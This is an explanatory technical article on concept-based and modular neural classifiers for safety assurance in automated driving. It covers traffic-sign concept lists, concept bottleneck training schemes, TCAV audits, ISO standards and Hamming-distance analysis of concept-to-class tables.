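# Concept-based and modular classifiers for safety-critical uses

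## What a concept-based classifier is and what safety engineers need from it

A concept-based classifier first detects features in an image that people can name, such as a red border or a triangular shape, and then derives the image's class from those features. Most image classifiers instead use a single trained network to go from pixels to class. Researchers have proposed the two-step design for uses in which a misclassification can injure someone, especially automated driving, because engineers who must vouch for the classifier can inspect the features it detected. This inspection is useful only to the extent that the detected features match their names.

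### Two routes to "speed limit 120"

An ordinary image classifier, typically a convolutional network (a stack of layers that filter the image for more and more complex patterns), computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. If training went well, it returns "speed limit 120" for a photograph of a round white sign with a red border and the number 120. The classifier computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

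In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues take the other approach to this same sign. Separate detectors check it for a list of 43 features. They find, for example, a round shape, a red border, a white main colour and the digits 0, 1 and 2, but no digit 5. Another component then matches the findings to a class, in the simplest case by looking for the best fit in a table with one row per sign. The list records which digits occur but not their order, which is enough to tell German speed limits apart. However, the row for 120 differs from the row for 100 only in the digit 2, and from the row for 20 only in the digit 1, so one missed digit could turn a 120 sign into a 100 or a 20.

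The features on the list are concepts, meaning features of the input that people can name and check, such as a colour, a shape or a body part. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that usage varies. Some researchers mean any notion that natural language can describe, others mean a meaningful region of the image, and others mean a logical predicate with fixed relations to other predicates. For safety work, people must be able to check a concept as well as name it, because a requirement on a concept is useless if two inspectors cannot agree whether an image shows it.

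In the usual notation, *x* is the image and *g* is the concept detector, which outputs whether, or how strongly, each concept is present. Its output *g*(*x*) is a list of values called the concept vector. The class head *f* turns that list into a class, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), whereas an ordinary network uses a single function from *x* to the class. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) apply a threshold to the detector's raw score for each concept, turning it into 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Each training example consists of an image, its concept vector and its class, so someone has to supply the concept values as well as the class labels.

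Their model is a concept bottleneck model, a design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network predicts all the concepts, and the class head receives only those predictions. Heidemann and colleagues instead train a separate network for each concept and call the result a modular concept model.

Both teams worked with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of photographs of 43 classes of German traffic sign. Regulations specify what each sign looks like, so deciding which concepts belong to each class takes little judgment. Much other research on concepts uses CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species annotated with features such as wing colour and bill shape. CUB is harder and in some ways more realistic, because plumage varies within a species, a branch may hide the wing, and annotators disagree.

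### What the safety engineer has to deliver

Costa de Araujo and colleagues place their classifier in a driving function for motorway construction zones. When the classifier recognises a roadwork sign, the system prompts the driver to take over. If it misses the sign, the car may enter the construction zone with nobody ready to steer. Before such a function goes on sale, an engineer has to produce requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and an argument that connects the two.

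Engineers start with what must not happen at the level of the vehicle, then break these requirements down into measurable properties of the classifier, such as recall (here, the share of roadwork signs that the classifier finds) and robustness to sensor noise. Each property needs a threshold. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, express the result as a contract in which, for every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A* about the road and the surrounding system, the model's output *M*(*i*) must satisfy the guarantees *G*. No realistic model satisfies such a contract for every input, so they relax it to a probability. Given that *A* holds, *G* must hold often enough to meet an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable accident rate, with each input weighted by how likely the car is to encounter it.

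Much of the difficulty comes from that weighting, because nobody can fully characterise the mix of situations on public roads. A failure rate from a test set applies to traffic only to the extent that the test set resembles traffic. Burton and Herd conclude that statistics alone will not solve this problem, and that engineers also need qualitative arguments, such as why a particular assumption is reasonable.

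In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, an overview of methods for neural networks in automated driving, Schwalbe (2023) requires that any method of gathering evidence measures what the claim needs, is known to work and has been applied correctly. For a claim about performance, she also requires the right metric, statistical significance and representative test data. High accuracy on GTSRB would satisfy few of these conditions for a real car.

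A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Costa de Araujo and colleagues take their wording from the safety researchers Kelly and Weaver, who ask that the argument be "clear, comprehensive and defensible". The argument is often laid out as a tree. The top level is a claim, for example that the classifier meets its safety requirements on motorways. Below it are narrower claims about the system's specification, data, design, test results and operation, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence.

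### Three standards for road vehicles

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape this work in the car industry. One of them, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware error or a systematic error in hardware or software (Burton, 2022, *Safety assurance under uncertainty*). This includes both a memory fault that corrupts the sign classifier's output and a programming mistake that swaps two class numbers.

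A classifier can also run as built and still misread a snow-covered sign. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse. Its central term, "functional insufficiency", means a limit of a correctly running function, such as poor generalisation, that can lead to a hazard. The limit may lie in the specification, if nobody considered snow, or in the performance, if the developers considered it and the network still fails. In Schwalbe's account, a triggering event such as snow causes a network that generalises poorly to give a wrong output, the car then takes an unsafe action, and a hazard results. ISO 21448 is the more important of the two standards for neural networks, because most of their dangerous errors involve no fault in the ordinary sense.

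ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts both to artificial intelligence. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data, testing, assurance arguments and operation. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work. It also sets no detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, and the document neither prohibits using a concept-based classifier instead of an ordinary network nor gives step-by-step instructions for doing so.

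The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a step below a full International Standard, and it is being replaced. ISO still lists the 2024 edition as published but has marked it "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and the lifecycle. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two companion reports begun in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to DIN's project entry, *Road vehicles*. For now, engineers work from the 2024 text and should expect its requirements to change.

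### Why a class label specifies so little

Conventional software has a written specification that a tester can compare with the program line by line, but much of a trained classifier's specification consists of labelled pictures. The label "roadwork" groups certain images together without giving the reason. A person could explain that the sign is triangular and white, with a red border and the symbol of a construction site, but the network receives none of this and may use any pattern that separates the training images. If most roadwork signs in the training set stood in front of orange barriers, the network could rely on the barriers instead of the signs. Measuring precision and recall on more labelled pictures will not expose the mistake if those pictures also contain the barriers.

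Safety engineers call the underlying problem the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification contains. Burton and Herd trace it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people, who understand the context, to machines that do not. The gap is narrower for a roadwork sign, which a traffic authority can define completely, than for a pedestrian, which nobody has completely defined in terms of pixels. Burton and Herd suggest that some systems might do better with the simpler requirement of detecting every obstacle, human or not.

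The specification is incomplete at the start, so developers fill it in as they go. Burton and Herd describe a safety lifecycle with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, developers collect data, train the model, test it and improve it. They also analyse which failures could violate a safety requirement and what caused them, and use the findings to set new requirements, collect new data or change the design. If the evidence never becomes good enough, the team has to renegotiate the requirements, for instance by adding a redundant sensor so that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate a weaker classifier. The outer loop begins after release. Experience on the road may justify looser operating limits, or it may reveal an unforeseen situation, in which case the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the safety argument holds again.

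Each iteration of either loop can require retraining the network. Heidemann and colleagues note that this is expensive, but a worse problem is that retraining changes the whole network at once. Fixing one weakness can therefore weaken something else, and the process isn't guaranteed to produce a model that meets all its safety goals together.

### What concepts could add, and the main doubt

With concepts, an engineer can write requirements for each feature as well as the class. For a roadwork sign, the engineer can specify the shape, colours and symbol, each with its own threshold. Heidemann and colleagues propose stricter requirements for concepts that matter more for safety. The digit 1 in the table of signs above would be a candidate, since it is the only concept that distinguishes 120 from 20.

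Concept-based classifiers also make errors easier to trace. Suppose a car on the motorway reads a 120 sign as a 20 and brakes hard. If the car used an ordinary network, the investigator would have only a photograph and a wrong score. With a concept-based classifier, the investigator might find in the log that every concept was correct except the digit 1, which would point to a fault in that detector. If all the concept values were correct, the class head would be the likely cause. The trace identifies the faulty part but doesn't explain why it failed.

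In a modular model, developers can repair the digit detector alone. They can train it on foreign signs if the digits are annotated, whereas an ordinary classifier would need data sorted into the German classes. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak detectors with additional signs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections, and the accuracy of the whole classifier rose slightly. This kind of repair is less practical when all concepts share one network, because retraining for one concept can disturb the others. Developers still need to test the complete system after a modular repair, because the class head now receives different inputs. Burton and Herd expect developers to show with every update that a gain in one property has not unacceptably harmed another.

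All three hopes depend on the assumption that an output named "digit 1" responds to the digit 1. The engineer chose the name, but the detector behind it is a neural network trained on labelled pictures, just like the classifier it replaces. Each detector in Heidemann and colleagues' model is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, so the model replaces one opaque network with more than forty. The semantic gap reappears on a smaller scale, because "red border" is also only a label on a set of images. But it is a far narrower label than "roadwork", which helps because a tester can recolour the border of a sign, leave everything else alone and check whether the output changes.

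Ordinary test scores cannot replace such experiments. In GTSRB only the stop sign is octagonal, so a detector for the stop symbol could learn to recognise octagons instead without losing accuracy. The stop detector of Heidemann and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 99.996% (the average of its accuracy on images with the symbol and on images without it), but a detector that recognised only octagons could have reached the same score.

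Even detectors that score well on their own concepts can mislead when combined. Lee and colleagues report that concept bottleneck models are repeatedly criticized for leakage, in which the concept outputs together can encode information beyond the named concepts because it raises accuracy. The class head may then use this extra information to reach the right class, and requirements written for the named concepts would not cover that part of the decision.

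## Choosing between explaining a finished network, a shared concept layer and separate concept networks

How far an engineer can rely on an output named "digit 1" depends partly on how the concept got into the model. A team can train an ordinary classifier and look for concepts inside it afterwards, build one network with a layer reserved for concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, or train a separate network for each concept, as in a modular concept model. These three approaches support different claims about the link between concepts and class, and they differ in how much labelling they need and how easily the team can change the model later.

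### Looking for concepts in a finished network

Explaining a finished network appeals to a team that already has an accurate classifier and doesn't want to rebuild it. A widely used method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It measures how sensitive the score for a class, such as "zebra", is to a concept, such as "striped".

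The analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures for contrast. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests. The analyst then picks a hidden layer and runs both sets through the network. For each picture, the layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier trained on these points finds the flat boundary that best separates striped pictures from random ones. The concept activation vector *v* is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

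Let *a* be the activations for one zebra photograph, and *h*(*a*) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The directional derivative *S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a tiny step along *v*. In a layer with only two units, a gradient of (3, −1) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) would give 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. This is positive, so moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives a score of 0.9. Because the score depends only on the sign of *S*, 0.9 can come from a strong influence or a barely measurable one.

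Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. They also tested the method on networks trained on pictures containing written captions, some of them wrong. They estimated how much each network depended on the captions by removing them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

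Researchers tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, which suggested why the network often graded grade 1 cases as 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the influence of these aneurysms on grade 1, but TCAV only measures such influence and provides no way to change it.

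In a safety case, it is risky to present a high TCAV score as evidence that a class depends on a concept, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained a network on pictures of simple shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, but in one version of the data, triangles were the only red shapes. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use redness, yet "red" had a high TCAV score. The vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". The octagon and the stop symbol, which always occur together in GTSRB, could cause the same confusion.

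The result can also depend on the layer. The measured influence of the concept "cross" was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although a linear classifier could detect the shapes in both layers with more than 93% accuracy. For skin lesions, linear classifiers detected clinical features with only 60–75% accuracy, compared with 80–90% for artefacts such as rulers in the picture, so the vectors for the medically important features were the least reliable.

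Better methods have reduced these errors. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network without any pictures containing a certain microscope artefact, then audited it with pictures in which the artefact often accompanied melanoma. The network could not have learned to use the artefact, but a linear probe (a classifier that reads one concept from a layer) attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. Scores based on concept activation vectors were also too high. ICON, the new method, jointly divides the variation in a layer among all the listed concepts and the class, and it attributed less than 1% to the artefact. It also reports how much variation no listed concept explains, which can show an engineer that the list is incomplete. On simulated images with known answers, ICON still misallocated about 22% and 34% of the importance in two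 inner layers, compared with 39% and 52% for the best competing methods.

In a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that such methods generally provide no causal evidence about what a concept does in the network's computation, but still consider the methods useful for audits. An engineer can therefore use a finding like the one about aneurysms to decide what to test next, but needs other evidence to claim that the network classifies a sign by its digits.

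### Splitting a trained network at its concepts

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes splitting a finished network into parts instead of only explaining it. The method is to find the points where the network's intermediate outputs correspond to concepts, remove weak connections and cut the network there. Developers would then retrain the parts if necessary and assess each one separately. This would turn an ordinary classifier into something close to a concept-based one, and the smaller parts would be easier to cover in a safety argument.

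Schwalbe and Schels tested whether they could find concepts in a trained network. They trained a small convolutional network on 15 GTSRB classes, which it classified with 98.2% accuracy, and looked for the digits on five types of speed limit sign. TCAV uses a whole layer at once, which makes it hard to locate a concept in the picture, as Schwalbe explains in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods. Schwalbe and Schels instead moved a window 3 units wide and 4 high across the output of the third convolutional layer. At each position, a linear detector predicted whether the window was centred on the digit. A single unit would have covered too little of the picture, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

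The detector is scored by the overlap between two masks, one showing where the digit is and the other where the detector places it. The score is the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over all test images and 1 added to each to avoid division by zero. A perfect detector scores 1. For the digit 3, the best setting averaged 0.473 over ten runs. Two regions of equal size get this score when they share about 64% of their area.

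The score depended heavily on how the researchers trained the detector. The best score came from binary cross-entropy, a standard loss function, after they first trained the detector to tell windows with a 3 from windows without one. Without this pretraining, binary cross-entropy reached only 0.094, and the best score was 0.325, from a loss function that rewarded overlap directly. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network lacks the concept, because the detector's training may have failed to find it.

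These results show that one can roughly locate a digit in one layer of one small network trained on highly uniform signs, but not that the network used the digit to choose the class. Schwalbe and Schels did not carry out the split, so it remains unknown how much accuracy the separated parts would have kept. They called the experiment a "minimal example" and left pedestrian detection to future work.

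### Training a shared concept layer

A team can train the network to produce a concept instead of searching for it afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues do this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept. An additional loss pushes each unit towards the annotated value of its concept, and the layers after the resized layer form the class head.

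They compare three ways of training the concept detector *g* and the class head *f*. Let *L* measure how far a predicted class is from the correct class *y*, and let *D* measure how far a predicted concept vector is from the annotated vector *c*, added up over the concepts. Training minimises the following quantities, summed over all training images:

- **Independent:** *D*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for the detector and, separately, *L*(*f*(*c*), *y*) for the class head. The head learns from annotated concepts but receives predicted ones when the model is in use.
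- **Sequential:** first *D*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for the detector, then *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) for the class head, with the detector frozen. The head learns from the detector's real outputs, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λD*(*g*(*x*), *c*) for both parts together, where the number *λ* sets the weight of the concepts.

As *λ* approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training, and nothing keeps the units matched to the concepts they are named after. With a very large *λ*, it approaches sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as the scheme that keeps concepts closest to their human meaning. Its drawback is that the class head is not trained on the detector's errors. Sequential training includes those errors and still keeps the class labels from influencing the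 detector.

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. In the first, a network grades knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. In the second, it identifies bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 concepts. They also ran a version of the bird task in which each species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different one during testing.

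| Training | Knee grade, typical error (root mean square) | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

On the knee task, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the two schemes that train the detector without class labels had error rates about 6.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. Joint training closed most of this gap.

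The knee result is more relevant to traffic signs, because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, much as regulations define a sign by its shape, colours and symbols. The knee labels also describe individual X-rays, whereas Koh and colleagues gave every picture of a bird species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) also describes this practice. A bird whose wing is hidden behind a branch keeps its label for wing colour, so a detector can do well by recognising the species instead of the wing.

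Changing the backgrounds tests for the kind of error that orange barriers might cause in a roadwork classifier. Concept models still misclassified nearly half the birds, but they did better because many species share each concept, so the training pictures showed it against many backgrounds. A "red border" detector would benefit in the same way, since many signs have red borders. But the construction-site symbol occurs only on roadwork signs, so its detector could still learn to recognise the barriers instead.

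Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the same concepts in the ordinary networks. On the bird data, the probes got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential models. This supports training a network to predict concepts from the start if the team already knows which ones it needs.

A concept layer also lets people correct the model. When the researchers replaced two concept values with a radiologist's readings, the error on the knees fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when they replaced all ten, as expected, since its class head was trained on annotated values. In a joint model with a very small *λ*, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because its concept outputs no longer matched the concepts they were named after and the class head had adapted to the mismatch.

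More recent designs have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The classifier in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) passes only hard concepts to the class head but models which concepts tend to occur together. It classified 72.4% of CUB pictures correctly, compared with 67.3% for a standard model with hard concepts and 67.5% for one with soft concepts. The comparison does not include an ordinary network, so it does not show how much of the gap remains.

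With a shared concept layer, the engineer can claim that the image affects the class only through the concept outputs. No explanation of a finished network can establish this. But the architecture does not guarantee what those outputs contain. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that intermediate values in networks built to explain themselves can still encode spurious correlations unless training constrains them. Barez and colleagues note that a concept layer loses accuracy if it omits a relevant feature, so the concept list also has to be complete enough for the task.

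### Training one network per concept

Heidemann and colleagues' final traffic sign classifier has 44 concept modules. The modules are trained without the class labels, so only the independent and sequential training schemes apply.

Separate concept networks can each learn from different data. Adding foreign signs, for example, improved four weak detectors. The Arabic sign collection had no usable examples of the exclamation mark, and the Belgian one had none of the arrow pointing to the bottom left, so the detectors for those concepts used only the other collections. With one shared network, every added picture would have needed labels for all the concepts.

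The extra data raised the balanced accuracy of the exclamation mark detector from 91.1% to 95.5% and that of the arrow detector from 84.5% to 89.2%. The accuracy of the whole classifier rose only from 97.66% to 97.83%. Only the gain for the exclamation mark was larger than one standard deviation across repeated training runs, and the test set contained as few as 60 examples of one of the other symbols. The experiment therefore shows that such a repair is possible, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

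For safety work, the more important result is that the other 40 modules kept their weights, so earlier tests of them remain valid. After retraining a shared network, the team would have to test every concept again.

This separation requires much more computation. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million adjustable weights, so 44 of them have nearly half a billion. A car would have to run all 44 networks on every sign, though they can run in parallel if the hardware allows it. Smaller networks might be enough for simple concepts. Heidemann and colleagues suggest choosing a different architecture for each module, or even a method without machine learning, but did not test this.

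Maintenance also grows with the number of modules, because each needs its own training data, test record and version history. Even if each of 44 modules were wrong on only one image in a thousand, independently of the others, about 4% of images would have at least one wrong concept. The class head has to tolerate such errors. In practice the errors will often coincide, because a blurred photograph affects every digit detector at once, and modules trained on the same photographs can learn the same misleading cues.

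It is also unclear how much modularity reduces accuracy. Heidemann and colleagues do not compare their 97.83% accuracy with that of an ordinary network trained on the same signs. Schwalbe and Schels's 98.2% cannot serve as the comparison because their network distinguished only 15 classes.

### Matching the design to the claim

For a new traffic sign classifier, a concept-based design is the better basis for a safety case, because an explanation added afterwards cannot show that the class follows from the concepts. Separate concept networks are worth the extra computation if the team expects to replace individual detectors often and the vehicle has enough computing power. Otherwise, a shared concept layer is preferable because it needs less computing power, and independent or sequential training keeps the class labels from influencing how the concepts are learned. Methods for explaining finished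 networks are still useful with either design, since each concept detector is an ordinary network that someone has to audit.

Labelling may take less work than it seems. Every sign of a class has the same design, so a table of 43 classes and 44 concepts, with 1,892 entries, can replace labels for individual photographs. As with the birds, such a table doesn't account for anything hidden in a particular picture. In medicine, Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor already examining an image may need little extra time to label its concepts. Some newer methods use text instead of human labels, but the resulting concepts are less certain.

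None of these studies trained all three designs on the same images, so the accuracy figures below do not rank them.

| | Explaining a finished network | Shared concept layer | One network per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Shows that a layer contains information about a concept and that the class score is sensitive to it; generally not that the class depends on it | The class depends on the image only through the concept outputs, though these may carry more than their names suggest | As for a shared layer; in addition, tests of unchanged modules stay valid after an update |
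| **Accuracy** | Unchanged, unless the team splits the network | No loss on knee X-rays; 2 to 7 percentage points lost on birds (Koh and colleagues) | 97.83% on 43 sign classes, with no ordinary network for comparison (Heidemann and colleagues) |
| **Annotation cost** | Low: a few dozen example pictures per concept | High: every training image needs all concept values, unless they follow from the class | Similar in total, but each picture needs labels only for the concepts it helps to train |
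| **Ease of change** | New concepts are easy to examine, but correcting one means retraining the whole network | Retraining for one concept can alter the others, so the team has to retest them all | The team can replace one module, then retest it and the whole classifier; it has many parts to run and maintain |

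## Choosing the concepts and writing the concept-to-class table

A team using a concept-based design can do much of the safety work before it trains any network. The team chooses which concepts to detect and writes a table of which concepts belong to each class. The table shows which classes a single wrong detection can confuse, and changing it takes far less work than retraining a network.

### From the signs to a list

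Heidemann and colleagues extended a list of traffic sign features from *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020). The earlier list describes the GTSRB signs by colour, four shapes, the ten digits and 13 symbols, such as a car, a bicycle and a construction site. Kronenberger and Haselhoff used these features to explain and check the output of a classifier that also received the image. Their list has no arrows, so "turn left", "turn right" and six other blue arrow signs get the same description. A classifier can use the image to tell these eight signs apart, but a class head that receives only concepts could not.

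Heidemann and colleagues dropped the colour black, as well as the digits 4 and 9, which appear on no speed-limit sign in GTSRB. They added twelve symbols, most of them arrows and curves. This gave them 43 concepts: four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols. GTSRB also has 43 classes, but this is a coincidence.

A concept omitted at this stage is hard to compensate for later. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark of artificial robots whose concept list omitted foot shape. Three of the models tested pass extra information from the image to the class head, so they could in principle have recovered the foot shape. None of them beat an ordinary network, even after the listed concepts were perfectly corrected. For traffic signs, the table must at least give each class a different set of concepts.

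### The table as a code

The engineer makes a table with one row per class of road sign and one column per concept, and enters 1 where the sign has the concept and 0 where it doesn't. The row for the yield sign, a white triangle with a red border and nothing on it, has three 1s and forty 0s.

Such a table works like the codes that engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), treat the true class as the message. The detectors transmit that class's row one position at a time, and some positions arrive wrong. The receiver then picks the row that differs from the received 0/1 vector in the fewest positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.

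Let *d* be the smallest number of concepts on which any two rows differ. Turning one row into another takes at least *d* wrong concepts, so a vector with up to *d* − 1 errors matches no row, and comparing it with the table detects them. If there are fewer than *d*/2 errors, the vector is still closer to the correct row than to any other, so picking the nearest row corrects them.

With *d* = 1, the table doesn't guarantee that the system can detect even a single error. With *d* = 2, the system can detect any single error but may not be able to correct it, because several rows may be equally near. With *d* = 3, the class head can correct any single error by choosing the nearest row, or the system can detect up to two errors by rejecting every vector that matches no row. It can't do both, because choosing the nearest row may assign a vector with two errors to the wrong class.

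Tables of nameable features tend to be weak error-correcting codes. Dietterich and Bakiri give an example in which six features, such as a vertical line or a closed curve, describe the ten handwritten digits. The rows for 4 and 5 differ in only one feature. They explain that this is typical because designers often add a feature just to separate two classes that are otherwise identical in the table. Their printed table also has identical rows for 0 and 8, although they describe all the rows as distinct, so it is worth using a program to compare rows.

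Their error-correcting code for the same digits has 15 columns and a smallest distance of 7, enough to correct three errors. But one of its columns is 1 for the digits 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9, which share no obvious visible feature. The same trade-off is much sharper for traffic signs. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a known construction called the Hadamard code. For 44 classes, it needs 43 columns, and every two rows differ in 22 positions. The traffic sign table also has 43 columns, but some of its rows differ in only one. An inspector can check whether a sign has a red border, but not whether it belongs to an arbitrary group of 22 signs. Safety engineers therefore have to accept the weaker code and add distance between signs that would be dangerous to confuse.

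### The yield sign

Heidemann and colleagues calculated the distances between the 16 triangular signs, the group with the most pairs at distance 1. Their original list had a single concept for "triangular". Roadwork and yield signs are both white and triangular with a red border, so their rows differ only in the construction symbol. The yield sign is at distance 1 from 14 of the 15 warning signs in this way. It is at distance 2 from "children crossing", which counts as showing both the pedestrian and children symbols.

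If the detector misses the construction symbol, the remaining concepts are exactly those of a yield sign, so the error can't be detected from the concept vector alone. This happened with the best model of Costa de Araujo and colleagues, whose list also has only one triangle concept. The model misclassified one roadwork sign in the test set as "yield" because it detected the white colour, the red border and the triangle but not the symbol. Conversely, if the detector falsely detects a construction symbol on a yield sign, the concepts exactly match those of a roadwork sign.

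Better symbol detectors would make such errors rarer. Heidemann and colleagues instead used a visible difference that their list had left out, which is that the triangle of a yield sign points downwards. They replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for each direction, which brought the list to 44. The relevant columns now look like this:

| | White | Red border | Triangle up | Triangle down | Construction symbol | Bicycle symbol |
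|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Roadwork** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bicycles crossing** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Roadwork with missed symbol** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yield and roadwork differ in both triangle concepts and in the symbol, so their distance has risen from 1 to 3. The vector in the last row no longer matches yield, which is now at distance 2. It is at distance 1 from roadwork, bicycles crossing and the 12 other warning signs with one symbol. The error is now visible, and the sign is probably a warning sign, but hard concepts aren't enough to tell which one. The split left the distances between warning signs unchanged, at 2 for most pairs.

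A falsely detected symbol on a yield sign is easier to correct. The vector is at distance 1 from the row for yield and 2 from the row for the warning sign with that symbol, so picking the nearest row gives the right class.

Soft concepts can sometimes break the tie between the warning signs. Suppose the detector for the construction symbol outputs 0.3, too low for the symbol to count as present, and the other symbol detectors output 0. Adding up the differences in each column gives a distance of 0.7 to roadwork, 1.3 to bicycles crossing and 2.3 to yield, so roadwork is nearest. With the single triangle concept, yield would still have been nearest, at a distance of 0.3.

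### What the split leaves open

The smallest distance in the table is still 1. "Pedestrians" and "children crossing" differ in one symbol, which Heidemann and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for safety, although this depends on what the car does with the class. Speed limits are a more serious case, because the row for 120 is one digit away from both 20 and 100. Similarly, "go straight or right" becomes "ahead only" if the detector for the right arrow fails.

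More concepts could help here too. A concept for "three-digit number" would put 120 and 20 at distance 2, so a missed digit 1 would at least be detectable. It would not increase the distance between 120 and 100. That pair would also need a concept such as "two zeros".

Even the yield sign has a close neighbour outside the group of triangles. "No vehicles" is a blank white circle with a red border, so it differs from yield only in shape, and the distance between them is 2 both before and after the split. If the detector misses the downward triangle, the detected concepts are equally close to both signs.

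An engineer therefore has to check more than the smallest distance or one group of signs. The 43 classes form only 903 pairs, so a program can sort them by distance and the engineer can review the closest ones. For each of these pairs, the engineer has to work out what the car would do wrong if it mistook either sign for the other. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 120 may make the car speed past a school, while the reverse error makes it brake for no reason.

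### Flipping concepts at random

Heidemann and colleagues tested the table without concept detectors. They took the correct concept vectors of GTSRB images, flipped up to about 5% of the 1s and the same share of the 0s, and passed the results to different class heads. One head picked the nearest row of the table. The others were a decision tree and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), each trained either on correct vectors or on vectors with 5% errors.

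With a single triangle concept, balanced accuracy fell noticeably faster for yield than for other classes with every class head. Training on faulty vectors made the trees more tolerant for most classes, but for yield it changed little or made things worse. More training can't solve this problem, because a roadwork sign with a missed symbol gives the class head the same input as a yield sign. After the triangle concept was split, accuracy for yield fell much less, and the results for the other classes hardly changed.

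The test is weaker evidence about missed symbols than it may seem. The original row for yield has three 1s and forty 0s, so an error rate of 5% produces an average of two false detections per image but only 0.15 missed concepts. The result for yield therefore mostly reflects false detections, whereas the roadwork sign in Costa de Araujo and colleagues' example was misclassified as yield because the classifier missed a symbol.

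Real detectors may also miss concepts more often than they give false alarms. Heidemann and colleagues' original detector for the arrow pointing to the bottom left had a balanced accuracy of 84.5%. If it never gave a false alarm, it must have missed almost a third of these arrows. Once a team has trained its detectors, it should repeat the test with each concept's measured miss and false-alarm rates.

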